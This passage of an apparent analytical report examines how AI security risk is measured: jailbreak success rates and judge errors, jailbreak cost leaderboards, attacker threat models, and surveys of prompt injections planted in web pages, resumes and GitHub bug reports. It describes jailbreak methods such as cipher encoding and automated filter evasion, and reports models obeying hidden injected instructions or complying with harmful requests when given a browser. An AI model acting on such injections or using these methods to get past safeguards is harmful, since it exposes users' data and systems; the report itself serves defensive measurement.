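The judges are probably better in ordinary use than these results suggest. People labelled only responses that one judge had already marked as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. It also leaves out harmful responses that the first judge missed, so the correction can lower an ASR but never raise it. The case against Best-of-N still seems strong, because a small error rate per response becomes a large one over thousands of tries.

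Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, since they often agreed on the wrong answer. Collecting more flagged responses for each request helped more. If 22% of flagged responses are real successes and the errors are independent, one flagged response means a 22% chance that the attack worked on that request, and five mean a 71% chance. Errors on the same request are probably related, so the real gain would be smaller.

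Another partial remedy is to use the same judge with and without the attack and report the difference. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) do this in *AILuminate Security*, a draft benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and call the difference the resilience gap. If the judge wrongly passes 10% of failures in both tests, most of those errors cancel out. This depends on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of responses, but the human labels suggest that its accuracy changes with the attack.

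### The best variant, the average and the union

Most attacks have settings, such as the number of examples in the prompt or the style of persuasion. Researchers often try several settings and report the best result. Some of its lead over the other results will be luck. If 36 versions of an attack all had a true success rate of 50% and researchers tested each one separately on 100 requests, the best would typically score about 60%.

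The variants may also differ a great deal. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested nine variants of PAIR, in which one model keeps revising a prompt according to the target's replies. They combined three styles of persuasion with one, two or three rounds of revision. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best variant scored 69% and the average was 39.7%. They express this gap as a share of the best score:

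> (69 − 39.7) ÷ 69 = 0.425

A value near 0 means the best score is typical of the attack, and a value near 1 means nearly all the variants do much worse than the best one.

The best variant's score can also be too low, because different variants work on different requests. After three rounds, the three styles scored 53%, 55% and 69%, but for 88% of the requests at least one style worked. Maple and colleagues call this last figure the union coverage and want defenders to use it when deciding what to patch.

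Which figure to use depends on the attacker. The best score fits one who has found the best settings, the average fits one who picks settings blindly, and the union fits one who tries them all and needs only one success. But trying more variants also means more attempts and more chances for the judge to err. Maple and colleagues don't compare the union with repeating the best variant equally often, so it isn't clear how much of the extra coverage comes from variety. If a defender blocked the other two styles, an attacker might still get most of the same answers by repeating the best one.

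### What the attacker gets

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give the attacker nothing useful. In 2024 Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT, a scoring method intended to catch such empty successes. They found that many published jailbreaks got answers that looked compliant but were worse than the model's answers to ordinary prompts. A refusal scores zero under their method. Any other answer gets marks from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and these convert to a score between 0 and 1:

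> score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues' grader follows these instructions and requires a score above 0.5, so it would fail that answer.

An attack can produce a convincing answer that is wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* told its labellers to mark compliance, so they could rate malware as harmful even if it wouldn't run. Whether correctness matters depends on the harm. *SceneJailEval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues) argues that truthfulness is relevant when judging help with violent crime but not hate speech, which does damage whether or not it is accurate. It uses different criteria for each of 14 kinds of harm.

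Where correctness does matter, researchers can measure it with harmless questions that have known answers. They ask the questions normally, ask them again inside a jailbreak, and compare the scores. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) named the loss the jailbreak tax:

> jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

"The Jailbreak Tax" (2025) tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku and measured how much accuracy the models lost when jailbroken. The loss ranged from almost nothing to over 90%, and it was among the largest for attacks that reword the request, such as PAIR. At the time, this gave defenders some reason to discount a high attack success rate for this kind of attack.

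That reason is now much weaker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using biology questions. On average, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while the strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Many of the jailbreaks put the request into a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, so the loss on current models may be even smaller.

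Most of the 28 jailbreaks didn't get past Anthropic's current filters, and some that did made the model less accurate. The more complex ciphers evaded the filter on 52% to 92% of a small set of 25 harmful requests but reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that gets a request past a filter, evaded the filter on 92% to 100% of the requests and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

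The researchers' conclusion is credible partly because it is unwelcome to their employer, Anthropic. But the questions were multiple choice, which makes the loss in performance look smaller than it is. With four options, a model that knows nothing still gets 25%, so a fall from 80% to 60% removes more than a quarter of what the model knew. The researchers also used the best of ten ways of asking for each jailbreak, which an amateur might not find. In an early test on a longer agentic task, a few jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average, so help with a long project may suffer more than answers to exam questions.

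### Rates that are too low

Harmless requests and lenient judges make a reported success rate too high, while weak attacks make it too low, especially in papers that present a new defence. Two of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked try to stop prompt injection by changing the prompt. One marks which parts of it to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after any outside text. A standard set of old attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but a search that kept adjusting to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in the team's competition also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second. Nasr and colleagues checked their automated successes by hand, so lenient judging doesn't explain the higher rate.

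According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), few studies have tested defences for web-browsing agents against attackers who adapt. In the paper's own tests, the attacker controls a pop-up on a web page and may revise it for up to ten rounds after seeing how the defended agent reacts. Many real attackers could make this modest effort if they had access to the same agent.

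A rate can also be too low because the researchers tested the model in a safer setting than the one where it will be used. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, now an old model, complied with 12% of harmful requests as a chatbot. When it controlled a web browser, it complied with 74%, without any jailbreak. The rate reached 100% when the attacker could choose from several jailbreaks. A company that planned to give GPT-4o a browser would have badly underestimated the risk if it had relied on the 12% figure.

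A system with a reported attack success rate of 0% may still have a serious weakness. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% (the usual 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. MLCommons' benchmark uses only well-known public attacks, which developers have had ample opportunity to train against, so a good grade on it is also weak evidence that a system would resist a determined attacker.

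High and low rates deserve different treatment, because one success that a person has checked proves that the attack can work, while a failure proves only that this attack failed on this occasion. A low rate should worry a defender more if real attackers have the access and money to do better.

### Questions to ask about a reported rate

Maple and colleagues also tested bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a secret code and then makes the harmful request in that code. They report that the best of 36 variants succeeded 81% of the time on Mistral-7B. They state their settings unusually clearly, so readers can work through the main questions about this figure.

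1. What were the requests? There were 100, from all seven of HarmBench's categories of harm. With so few, sampling error alone gives a range of about 72% to 87%.
2. What was the target? It was a small open model from 2023. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best variant scored only 17%.
3. How many tries did each request get? The 81% allows one response per request. At least one of the 36 variants worked on every request, but that 100% allows 36 tries.
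4. Who judged the responses? Maple and colleagues used the HarmBench judge, which did poorly against human labels, and they report no error rates for it. It doesn't pass answers at random, though, since it passed none at all for 15 of the variants.
5. How typical is the best variant? The average of all 36 was 15.94%, so the best score is about five times the average. It probably wasn't a fluke, because a neighbouring variant scored 80%.
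6. Would the answers help an attacker? The judge looks for harmful content, but nobody checked whether the instructions would work.
7. Did the attacker adapt to a defence? There was no added defence to adapt to, so the figure can't show how well a filter would hold up.
8. How does the model do without the attack? The paper gives no rate for the plain requests, and this turns out to matter most.

Bijection learning has a setting for how many letters the code leaves unchanged. The variant that scored 81% leaves all 26 unchanged, so the model receives the harmful request in plain English, after an example also in plain English. The six variants of this kind average 66%, while the 30 that change any letters average 6%.

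So the 81% seems to have little to do with secret codes. Mistral-7B will apparently answer most harmful requests with hardly any disguise. A company that used this model and read only the headline figure might buy a tool to detect encoded text, when it would do better to add a basic filter for harmful requests or choose another model.

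## Comparing the attacker in the paper with attackers on a deployed system

An attack's measured success rate applies to the attacker the researchers assumed. Before using it, a defender needs to check whether anyone likely to attack their system has the same goal, knowledge, access, number of tries, money and skill. They also need to check whether such a person would have an easier way to achieve that goal.

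### A nurse who opens the wrong record

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) makes most of this comparison for a 2023 paper about hospitals. A hospital can use a model to flag staff who open patient records without a good reason. In the 2023 paper, a doctor or nurse gets past the model by opening a series of other records as cover.

The attacker's goal is realistic, since an employee may be curious about a patient or want to sell the information. But the attacker in the paper also knows the detection model's internal workings and has seen at least 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 accesses, which is harder to believe. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140 accesses. This estimate is surely too low, because doctors open some records more than once and notice what colleagues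 do, but even ten times as many would be less than 2% of the log.

A nurse would also have trouble getting access to the model and querying it. The hospital's IT staff would normally run the model, so the nurse would have to ask for access, which would look odd, and then send a stream of test queries unnoticed. An accomplice in IT could help, but could also simply bypass the detector. With only the partial log, the attack still hid the target record 70% of the time, but the hospital would be wrong to use that figure as the chance that a nosy nurse succeeds.

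Many attacks described in papers have an easier alternative. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, discuss an attacker who alters a medical scan so that a model misdiagnoses cancer. Anyone who could do that undetected could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record. They also doubt that anyone would steal a translation service by querying it, because a product with over 100 languages has about 5,000 language pairs to copy. This second argument is less convincing, since a thief might want only one pair.

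### Simple tactics before language-model agents

Money and skill are harder to compare because papers seldom report them well. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 57% of their 88 papers tried to measure the cost of an attack or defence, but often left out people's time and expertise. One of their three case studies, a 2021 contest, shows how misleading that omission can be. Teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that each got past seven detectors and still looked the same. Four teams succeeded with all ten pages. The winners used 320 queries, the third team 608 and the fourth 9,982.

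By that measure the winners' attack ranked first. But the winners, two Kaspersky scientists, finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, though they spent part of that time waiting to see what their rivals did. The third team was one person, who finished on day 12. The fourth team had automated its attack and probably put in little work. A criminal facing a detector that allows 10,000 queries would probably prefer the fourth team's method, even though it ranked last of the four.

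A real system may not allow so many queries. In the Facebook case study, the first layer blocks rapid automated queries. A spammer who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response next time. Many published attacks work by making a small change, seeing how the model reacts and adjusting, which is difficult with feedback this poor.

The third case study is the search through the phishing detector's logs. The phishers had used tricks, such as blurring a logo, that take almost no effort and require no knowledge of the model.

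A defender has to read a paper's stated conditions to learn what its attacker knows, because papers don't label attackers consistently. "White-box" usually means that the attacker knows how the model works inside, and "black-box" that they can only send inputs and see outputs. But Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose white-box attacker has the training data, another whose white-box attacker doesn't, and a third that calls much the same attacker grey-box.

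### What owners let outsiders do

From April to July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work on AI systems what access outsiders have to those systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) compares the answers with what the six most studied attacks require. These attacks are evasion (with adversarial examples), model stealing, poisoning, backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), one that reveals whether a record was in the training data, and one that reveals what the training data was like in general.

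All six attacks were possible on some of the systems. However, research often gives attackers more access than system owners do. Of the respondents, 32.8% let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, while 25.1% gave them no access. Only 4.1% of the systems were open to white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries attacks need with the number owners allow. Most evasion papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. The 4.8% figure overstates the mismatch, because a system that allows unlimited queries also allows 500. The last column below adds up every system that would permit the attack, and gives a range because the survey recorded limits only in broad bands.

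| Queries needed | Evasion papers | Model-stealing papers | Systems that allow enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 29–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 24–29% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 17–24% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 16–17% |

The typical evasion attack could make enough queries on about a quarter of the systems. The true share may be higher, since 19% of respondents didn't answer. If a paper cuts the queries an attack needs from 200,000 to 50, the attack can reach roughly twice as many systems, and possibly more. A defender who once dismissed an attack therefore has good reason to reread the literature on it.

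Poisoning papers gave the attacker more power. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. But 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data. About half of those systems still used, or may have used, some data from public sources, where an attacker could plant material. However, someone who controls a few web pages can't alter 10% of the data a company collects from the web. A more likely route may be a model that was tampered with before the company got it, since 48.1% of respondents adapted models from third parties.

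The survey answers are self-reported and come mostly from Europe and North America. Grosse and colleagues also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey doesn't represent the many companies that now build products on someone else's language model. Respondents who knew more about AI security didn't give outsiders less access. System owners probably set access for business reasons, which suggests that some could tighten it easily.

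### Changing the system instead of the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should do that rather than pay for a robust model, meaning one trained to withstand attacks. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a robust one has accuracy A − z, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. Suppose also that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else. The ordinary model's error rate is then 1 − A + pA and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is better only when

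> p × A > z

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

Real losses can be much larger. Eykholt and colleagues trained a small image classifier both ways, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.07% to 82.60%. By the formula, more than 11% of inputs would have to be attacks before the robust model was worth having. Even that threshold is too low, because the robust model got only 51.59% of images right under a white-box attack (the ordinary one got 2.25%). With those figures the threshold rises to about 17.5%, a share of attacks that few businesses are likely to face.

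The result depends heavily on assuming that all mistakes are equally harmful. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls from 17.5% to about 0.2%. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ this much, for example when a fraudster gets a loan and moves the money abroad. They recommend that banks, governments and companies whose models end up in other companies' products consider robust models.

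For everyone else, Raff and colleagues recommend changes to the system around the model. In China, a tax authority lost $77 million to fraudsters who used fake faces. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the fraudsters used a modified phone to feed deepfakes straight to the recognition software, and they could apparently retry without penalty. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key, which would have prevented much of the fraud even with the same face recognition model. Other options are to require a credit card before anyone can query a model, to retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working, and to digitally sign each training example so that later tampering can be detected.

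Some experimental evidence supports this approach. Eykholt and colleagues added a monitor that stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when two are nearly identical. Two standard attacks had succeeded in all 100 trials without the monitor, but with it the white-box attack succeeded in 41 trials against the ordinary model and 7 against the robust one, and the black-box attack in 24 and 13, respectively. An attacker can beat the monitor by sending enough harmless queries between similar ones, but this takes longer and costs more. The robust model and the monitor worked better together than either did alone, so a company that can afford both may still want both.

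The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of how often attacks happen. Raff and colleagues use their own judgement to rate how common each kind of attack is, and they put poisoning close to zero, although spammers had tried to poison Gmail's filter on a large scale. Their case studies also leave out attacks carried out without algorithms, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Apruzzese and colleagues found that real adversaries use simple attacks like these.

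Raff and colleagues describe one case in which system design could do little to prevent an attack. Researchers studied the antivirus product Cylance and found text that they could add to malware to make it look harmless. The company sold the product to the public, so anyone could do this at home, and no sign-up rule or query monitor would have helped. Raff and colleagues concede that a more robust model was one of the few remedies.

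### Agents that must read untrusted text

When Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in 2022, companies had not yet given language models free access to their email, browsers and payment systems. In papers about agents that can use these tools, the attacker often needs very little access. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls a single input, such as a web page or an email, and can't change the model or the software around it. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) excludes attacks on the model's internals. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that prompt injection and the abuse of an agent's tools both work for black-box attackers.

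This closes much of the gap in knowledge and access. It also changes the implications of the finding that real attackers use simple tactics. Those tactics differed from the published attacks on image classifiers, but a few sentences of plain English may be both a simple tactic and a published attack when the target is an agent.

Some papers on language models still assume more access than a deployed system would normally give. *TASO* (2025), a paper on jailbreaks, gives the attacker full access to open models and, for closed ones, the probabilities of the most likely next words. A company's website chatbot would normally show only the words. By contrast, *Just Ask* (2026), a paper on extracting a developer's hidden instructions, allows the attacker only a chat connection with limits on queries and cost.

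Many of the design changes that Raff and colleagues recommend don't work against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker isn't the user. A person who sends a malicious email doesn't need an account with the assistant's owner, so a credit card check won't stop them. A query monitor checks only the customer's requests, which look normal. A digital signature can prove who sent the email, but not that the text is harmless. If the assistant is a product on general sale, the attacker can also buy a copy and practice the attack on it, as the researchers did with Cylance.

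Developers can't fall back on a robust model either, because Nasr and colleagues easily broke most of the defences they tested. The remaining option is to limit what the agent can do. An assistant that summarises email but can't send anything can't forward private messages, even if an email contains instructions to do so. An agent that pays invoices is harder to protect, because it has to take amounts and account numbers from documents that outsiders write. Its owner can restrict payments to known suppliers and require a person to approve large ones. With these limits, injections may succeed as often as before but will do less damage.

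Choosing among such controls requires looking at the whole system. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) represents each attacker goal as a tree of possible routes through users, the web application, the model and its tools, and examines which controls make those routes hardest to exploit for a given budget.

### The price of a jailbreak

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out that an attack success rate measured with a fixed number of queries does not account for differences in how much computation attacks require. They propose counting the computing operations each attack uses. Another measure is expert time. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that the institute could jailbreak every leading model it tested, but that the time needed for some had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

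FAR.AI measures cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The researchers tested the candidates on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They called a candidate universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area. To save money, they tried each candidate on 8 requests, then 24, then all 72, and dropped it if it failed on more than half at either of the first two stages.

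The 75% rule also makes the result less sensitive to a lenient judge, because occasional false positives can't bring a useless candidate up to 54 passes out of 72 requests. When people checked 600 responses, the automated judge had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

The cost of finding a universal jailbreak is roughly

> price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate

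Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and one candidate in 100 is universal. Timm and colleagues calculate that an attacker needs about 103 attempts to be confident that a candidate is reliable. Testing every candidate that thoroughly would cost 100 × 103 × $0.10, or $1,030. If the attacker tries 8 requests first and continues with only the 5% of candidates that look promising, the average falls to about 13 attempts per candidate and the cost to about $130. (The full method also adjusts for candidates that are nearly the same.)

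These are the results for the models on sale in July 2026:

| | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average spend per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

For the last two, the researchers are 95% confident that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. They give the same figure for Grok and Gemini in biology, where no candidate was universal either. The figure mainly reflects how much testing they did, so it can't show which of these safeguards is strongest.

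FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold spread compares the $14,200 lower bound for the two strongest models with the $58 average for Grok, which is a different kind of estimate. When the cost formula is used for both, the gap is at least 139-fold in chemistry ($102 against $14,200) and 69-fold in cyber ($206 against $14,200). That is still a very large difference between products a customer might think interchangeable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by describing $58 as enough for an attack that works on Grok in every area. The technical report gives $58 as the average for a jailbreak that works in at least one area, and none worked in biology.

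The dollar figures cover only the cost of queries for someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the skill and time needed to build one, and the risk that the developer will close the attacker's account. They also don't account for jailbreaks that adjust to the target's replies, such as the Boundary Point method that got past Anthropic's filters in tests by Zhu and colleagues. An attacker who used one might jailbreak Fable 5 for less than $14,200. An attacker who wants a single answer also doesn't need a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of all requests.

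The price of breaking a model is most useful when compared with what the attacker stands to gain and what the alternatives cost. FAR.AI expects people whom one model refuses to try another, so the weakest available model sets the price of help with, say, a chemical weapon. Models that anyone can download may be cheaper still, since Davies found them about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A company that runs its chatbot on GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore see few serious attempts to get such help. But an attacker who wants that company's customer records can't get them by switching to another model, such as Grok. The relevant price is then the cost of breaking into this particular system, including everything the company has connected to the model, and a leaderboard of models doesn't measure that.

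## Estimating how often AI systems are attacked in practice

A defender needs a base rate to estimate attempts per year, the first term of the risk formula. A base rate requires a population, a period, an event that everyone would count the same way, and a way to detect that event.

Most public statements about AI attacks lack at least one of these. AI News (2026) reported that web pages are "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed this to Google. Google had found pages with hidden instructions but had not reported any agent obeying them.

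*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, reports that 14.2% of prompt injections aim to destroy data, but not how many pages the team examined. The share could be 14.2% whether one web page in a thousand carries an injection or one in a billion.

EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 68 case studies in MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, but they have accumulated since 2020, so the total isn't a yearly figure. The 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's face checks over six months are closer to a base rate, because they cover a clearly defined event over a fixed period. But they include only the attempts the company noticed, and nobody can calculate what share of checks were attacks without knowing how many checks it ran.

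### Planted instructions on the web

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which describes a search of the public web for indirect prompt injection. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. A program first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases, such as those addressed to any AI reading the page. Google's model Gemini then judged what the text was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results. These later steps were needed because most of the matches were research papers, blog posts and teaching material about prompt injection.

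Most of what remained was fairly mild. Some site owners played pranks, such as telling AI assistants to change their tone. Others wanted assistants to add context to a summary or recommend their business. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. The two groups Google classed as malicious were a small number of attempts to steal data and some instructions to delete the files on the user's machine. Google thought most of the people responsible were experimenting or joking, and it saw no significant use of the more advanced methods for stealing data that researchers had published in 2025.

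The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year. But Google gives no counts, and a rise from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance, unlike a rise from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases. They reviewed 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 pages and 11 hosts per million.

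They found another 3,312 injections through two search engines for internet-connected servers. These can't go into the rate, because the researchers searched for the phrases directly and had no fixed population. They do help to show what people use injections for:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
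| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Some injections have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than the total. The 13 attempts at theft were on 10 pages. Even if all 10 came from Common Crawl, that would be one page in 120 million.

Site operators had placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Only 1.8% were in comments and similar places, where an outsider can plant text on a site that other people trust. Many injections also stay up for a long time. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection then. A snapshot therefore measures how many injections exist at one time, and adding up monthly snapshots would count the same ones repeatedly. To estimate attempts per year, researchers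 would have to count new injections or, better, how often AI systems read them.

### Planted text and successful attacks

An injection has no effect unless a model reads and follows it. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 differently worded injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received plain text, which strips out the signs that a passage was hidden, and it reached 8% for small models. It was 1.1% with the page's HTML code and 0.2% with the server's raw response, but these rates were low partly because many models couldn't process such long inputs at all. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

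These figures allow a rough estimate for an assistant that reads a million web pages a year as plain text:

> 1,000,000 pages × 8 injected pages per million × 3.9% = about 0.3 successes a year

That is about one successful injection every three years, and the most likely result is a nonsensical summary. The estimate assumes that the assistant reads pages at random. Injections are less common on the most popular sites, so the rate may be lower for ordinary browsing and higher for an agent that searches obscure sites. The estimate also assumes that the 100 test injections are typical of those the assistant would encounter, and it doesn't cover attacks aimed at this company in particular.

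Some people plant injections for profit. Unit 42 describes a scam advertisement for "military" glasses whose page contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. It also describes twelve shorter cases, including pages with instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, make a donation or delete a database. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively weaponising the technique. That is a fair description of what they plant, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked against a deployed ad reviewer.

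Unit 42 grades severity by the attacker's apparent intent because it can't see which attacks succeed. A page with instructions to delete a database is therefore rated "critical" even if no agent with database access has ever read it. The mix of purposes also depends on where researchers look. In the data of Khodayari and colleagues, instructions to run harmful commands, the closest category to data destruction, make up about 1% of injections, compared with 14.2% for data destruction in Unit 42's data.

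Nobody has shown that a large organised campaign is behind these pages. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought that wording shared across sites pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, but saw no sign of coordination. Shared wording is weak evidence of an organised campaign because people also copy jokes and anti-scraping tricks from each other.

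### Resumes and bug reports

Someone who plants text on a web page usually can't know which AI, if any, will read it. Job applicants have a much better idea, and a stronger motive to plant text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real resumes from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. About 1% contained text that the applicant had hidden from human readers, for example in white letters or a tiny font, to influence automated screening.

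More than 90% of the resumes with hidden text contained no instruction. Applicants had instead hidden extra keywords, such as skills, which is an old trick that also works on software without a language model. So the rate is about one resume in 100 if any hidden text counts as an injection, and less than one in 1,000 if the text has to contain an instruction. The share of resumes with hidden text spiked in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but their number kept growing because people sent in more resumes.

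GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offers attackers more valuable targets. AI agents there read bug reports that anyone can file, and many hold credentials that let them change the project. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026. They looked for any text, regardless of wording, that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents. They found 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI. Two-thirds of these were projects' notes to their own agents, and 43 were attacks.

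| Population | Event | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resumes | Any hidden text meant to sway screening | 1 in 100 |
| Resumes | A hidden instruction | Under 1 in 1,000 |
| Web pages | Any recognised injection | 1 in 120,000 |
| GitHub items | An attack on someone else's agent | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Web pages | An attempt to steal data | At most 1 in 120 million |

The GitHub figure took a lot of manual work. An AI classifier had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but people confirmed only 32 of them. The classifier had given the other 11 attacks a different label. If Nakibly and Babo had trusted the classifier, they would have reported about 24 times as many attacks.

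Some of the 43 also may not count as exploitation in the wild. One account filed 11 of them in one day, in its own projects, to get other people's agents to follow it and star its work. Six others sent data to services that security researchers favour for testing, and several targeted companies that pay bounties for flaws. Nakibly and Babo left out clearly harmless tests but kept these, since a test that captures a real password is as dangerous as an attack. This rule is reasonable for counting threats to a project, but a defender who wants to know how many criminals are active should expect a lower number.

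The number of attacks shows no upward trend. Nakibly and Babo found 15, 5, 8 and 4 attacks in the four months from June 2026. Hidden text addressed to AI more than doubled as a share of new items over the same period, but reporting that increase alone would lead most readers to think, wrongly, that attacks were increasing.

The average over all of GitHub also understates how often prominent projects are attacked. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, received four between item 21,573 in March and item 28,901 in August. GitHub numbers a project's items in sequence, so about 7,300 items included four attacks, or roughly one in 2,000. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast with the average, because Gemini CLI was the most heavily attacked project and the range begins and ends with an attack.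 Even so, its rate is probably hundreds of times the average.

Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks offline on five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked once the researchers removed the hidden comments from the text. At the average rate, these attacks are a minor concern for a small project with few outside contributors. A well-known project whose agent holds valuable credentials should expect attempts and plan for them now.

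### Jailbreak attempts

Jailbreaks are far more common, but most of the people who try them aren't criminals. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed roughly 900 chatbot users, and 228 of them, about a quarter, said they had tried to jailbreak one. Many wanted to test the chatbot's limits, amuse themselves or get information it had refused to give. Respondents reported only whether they had ever tried, so the survey doesn't measure how many attempts they make per year.

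*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts in real conversation logs were not significantly more complex than ordinary chats. This fits the earlier evidence that real attackers prefer simple tactics. Users kept trying as often as before, but newer models gave fewer toxic replies, so the number of successes can fall while the number of attempts holds steady. However, toxicity is a limited measure of harm, because a polite, accurate answer about how to commit a crime may not register as toxic.

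Companies that run chatbots could measure the frequency of attacks far better, since they can see the conversations. But their public reports on misuse mostly describe selected cases and banned accounts. A developer could publish the number of serious jailbreak attempts per million conversations and the share that succeeded, without revealing how any of them worked.

### Poisoning and evasion in the catalogues

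Researchers have no census of poisoning or evasion comparable to the one of GitHub, so defenders rely on catalogues of cases such as ATLAS. ATLAS includes both real attacks and exercises. It labels each case study as one or the other, according to Practical DevSecOps, but the mixture is easy to overlook. EC-Council calls all the case studies "real-world", and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* describes them as "real attacks on real systems".

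The cases that people cite most often are a similar mixture:

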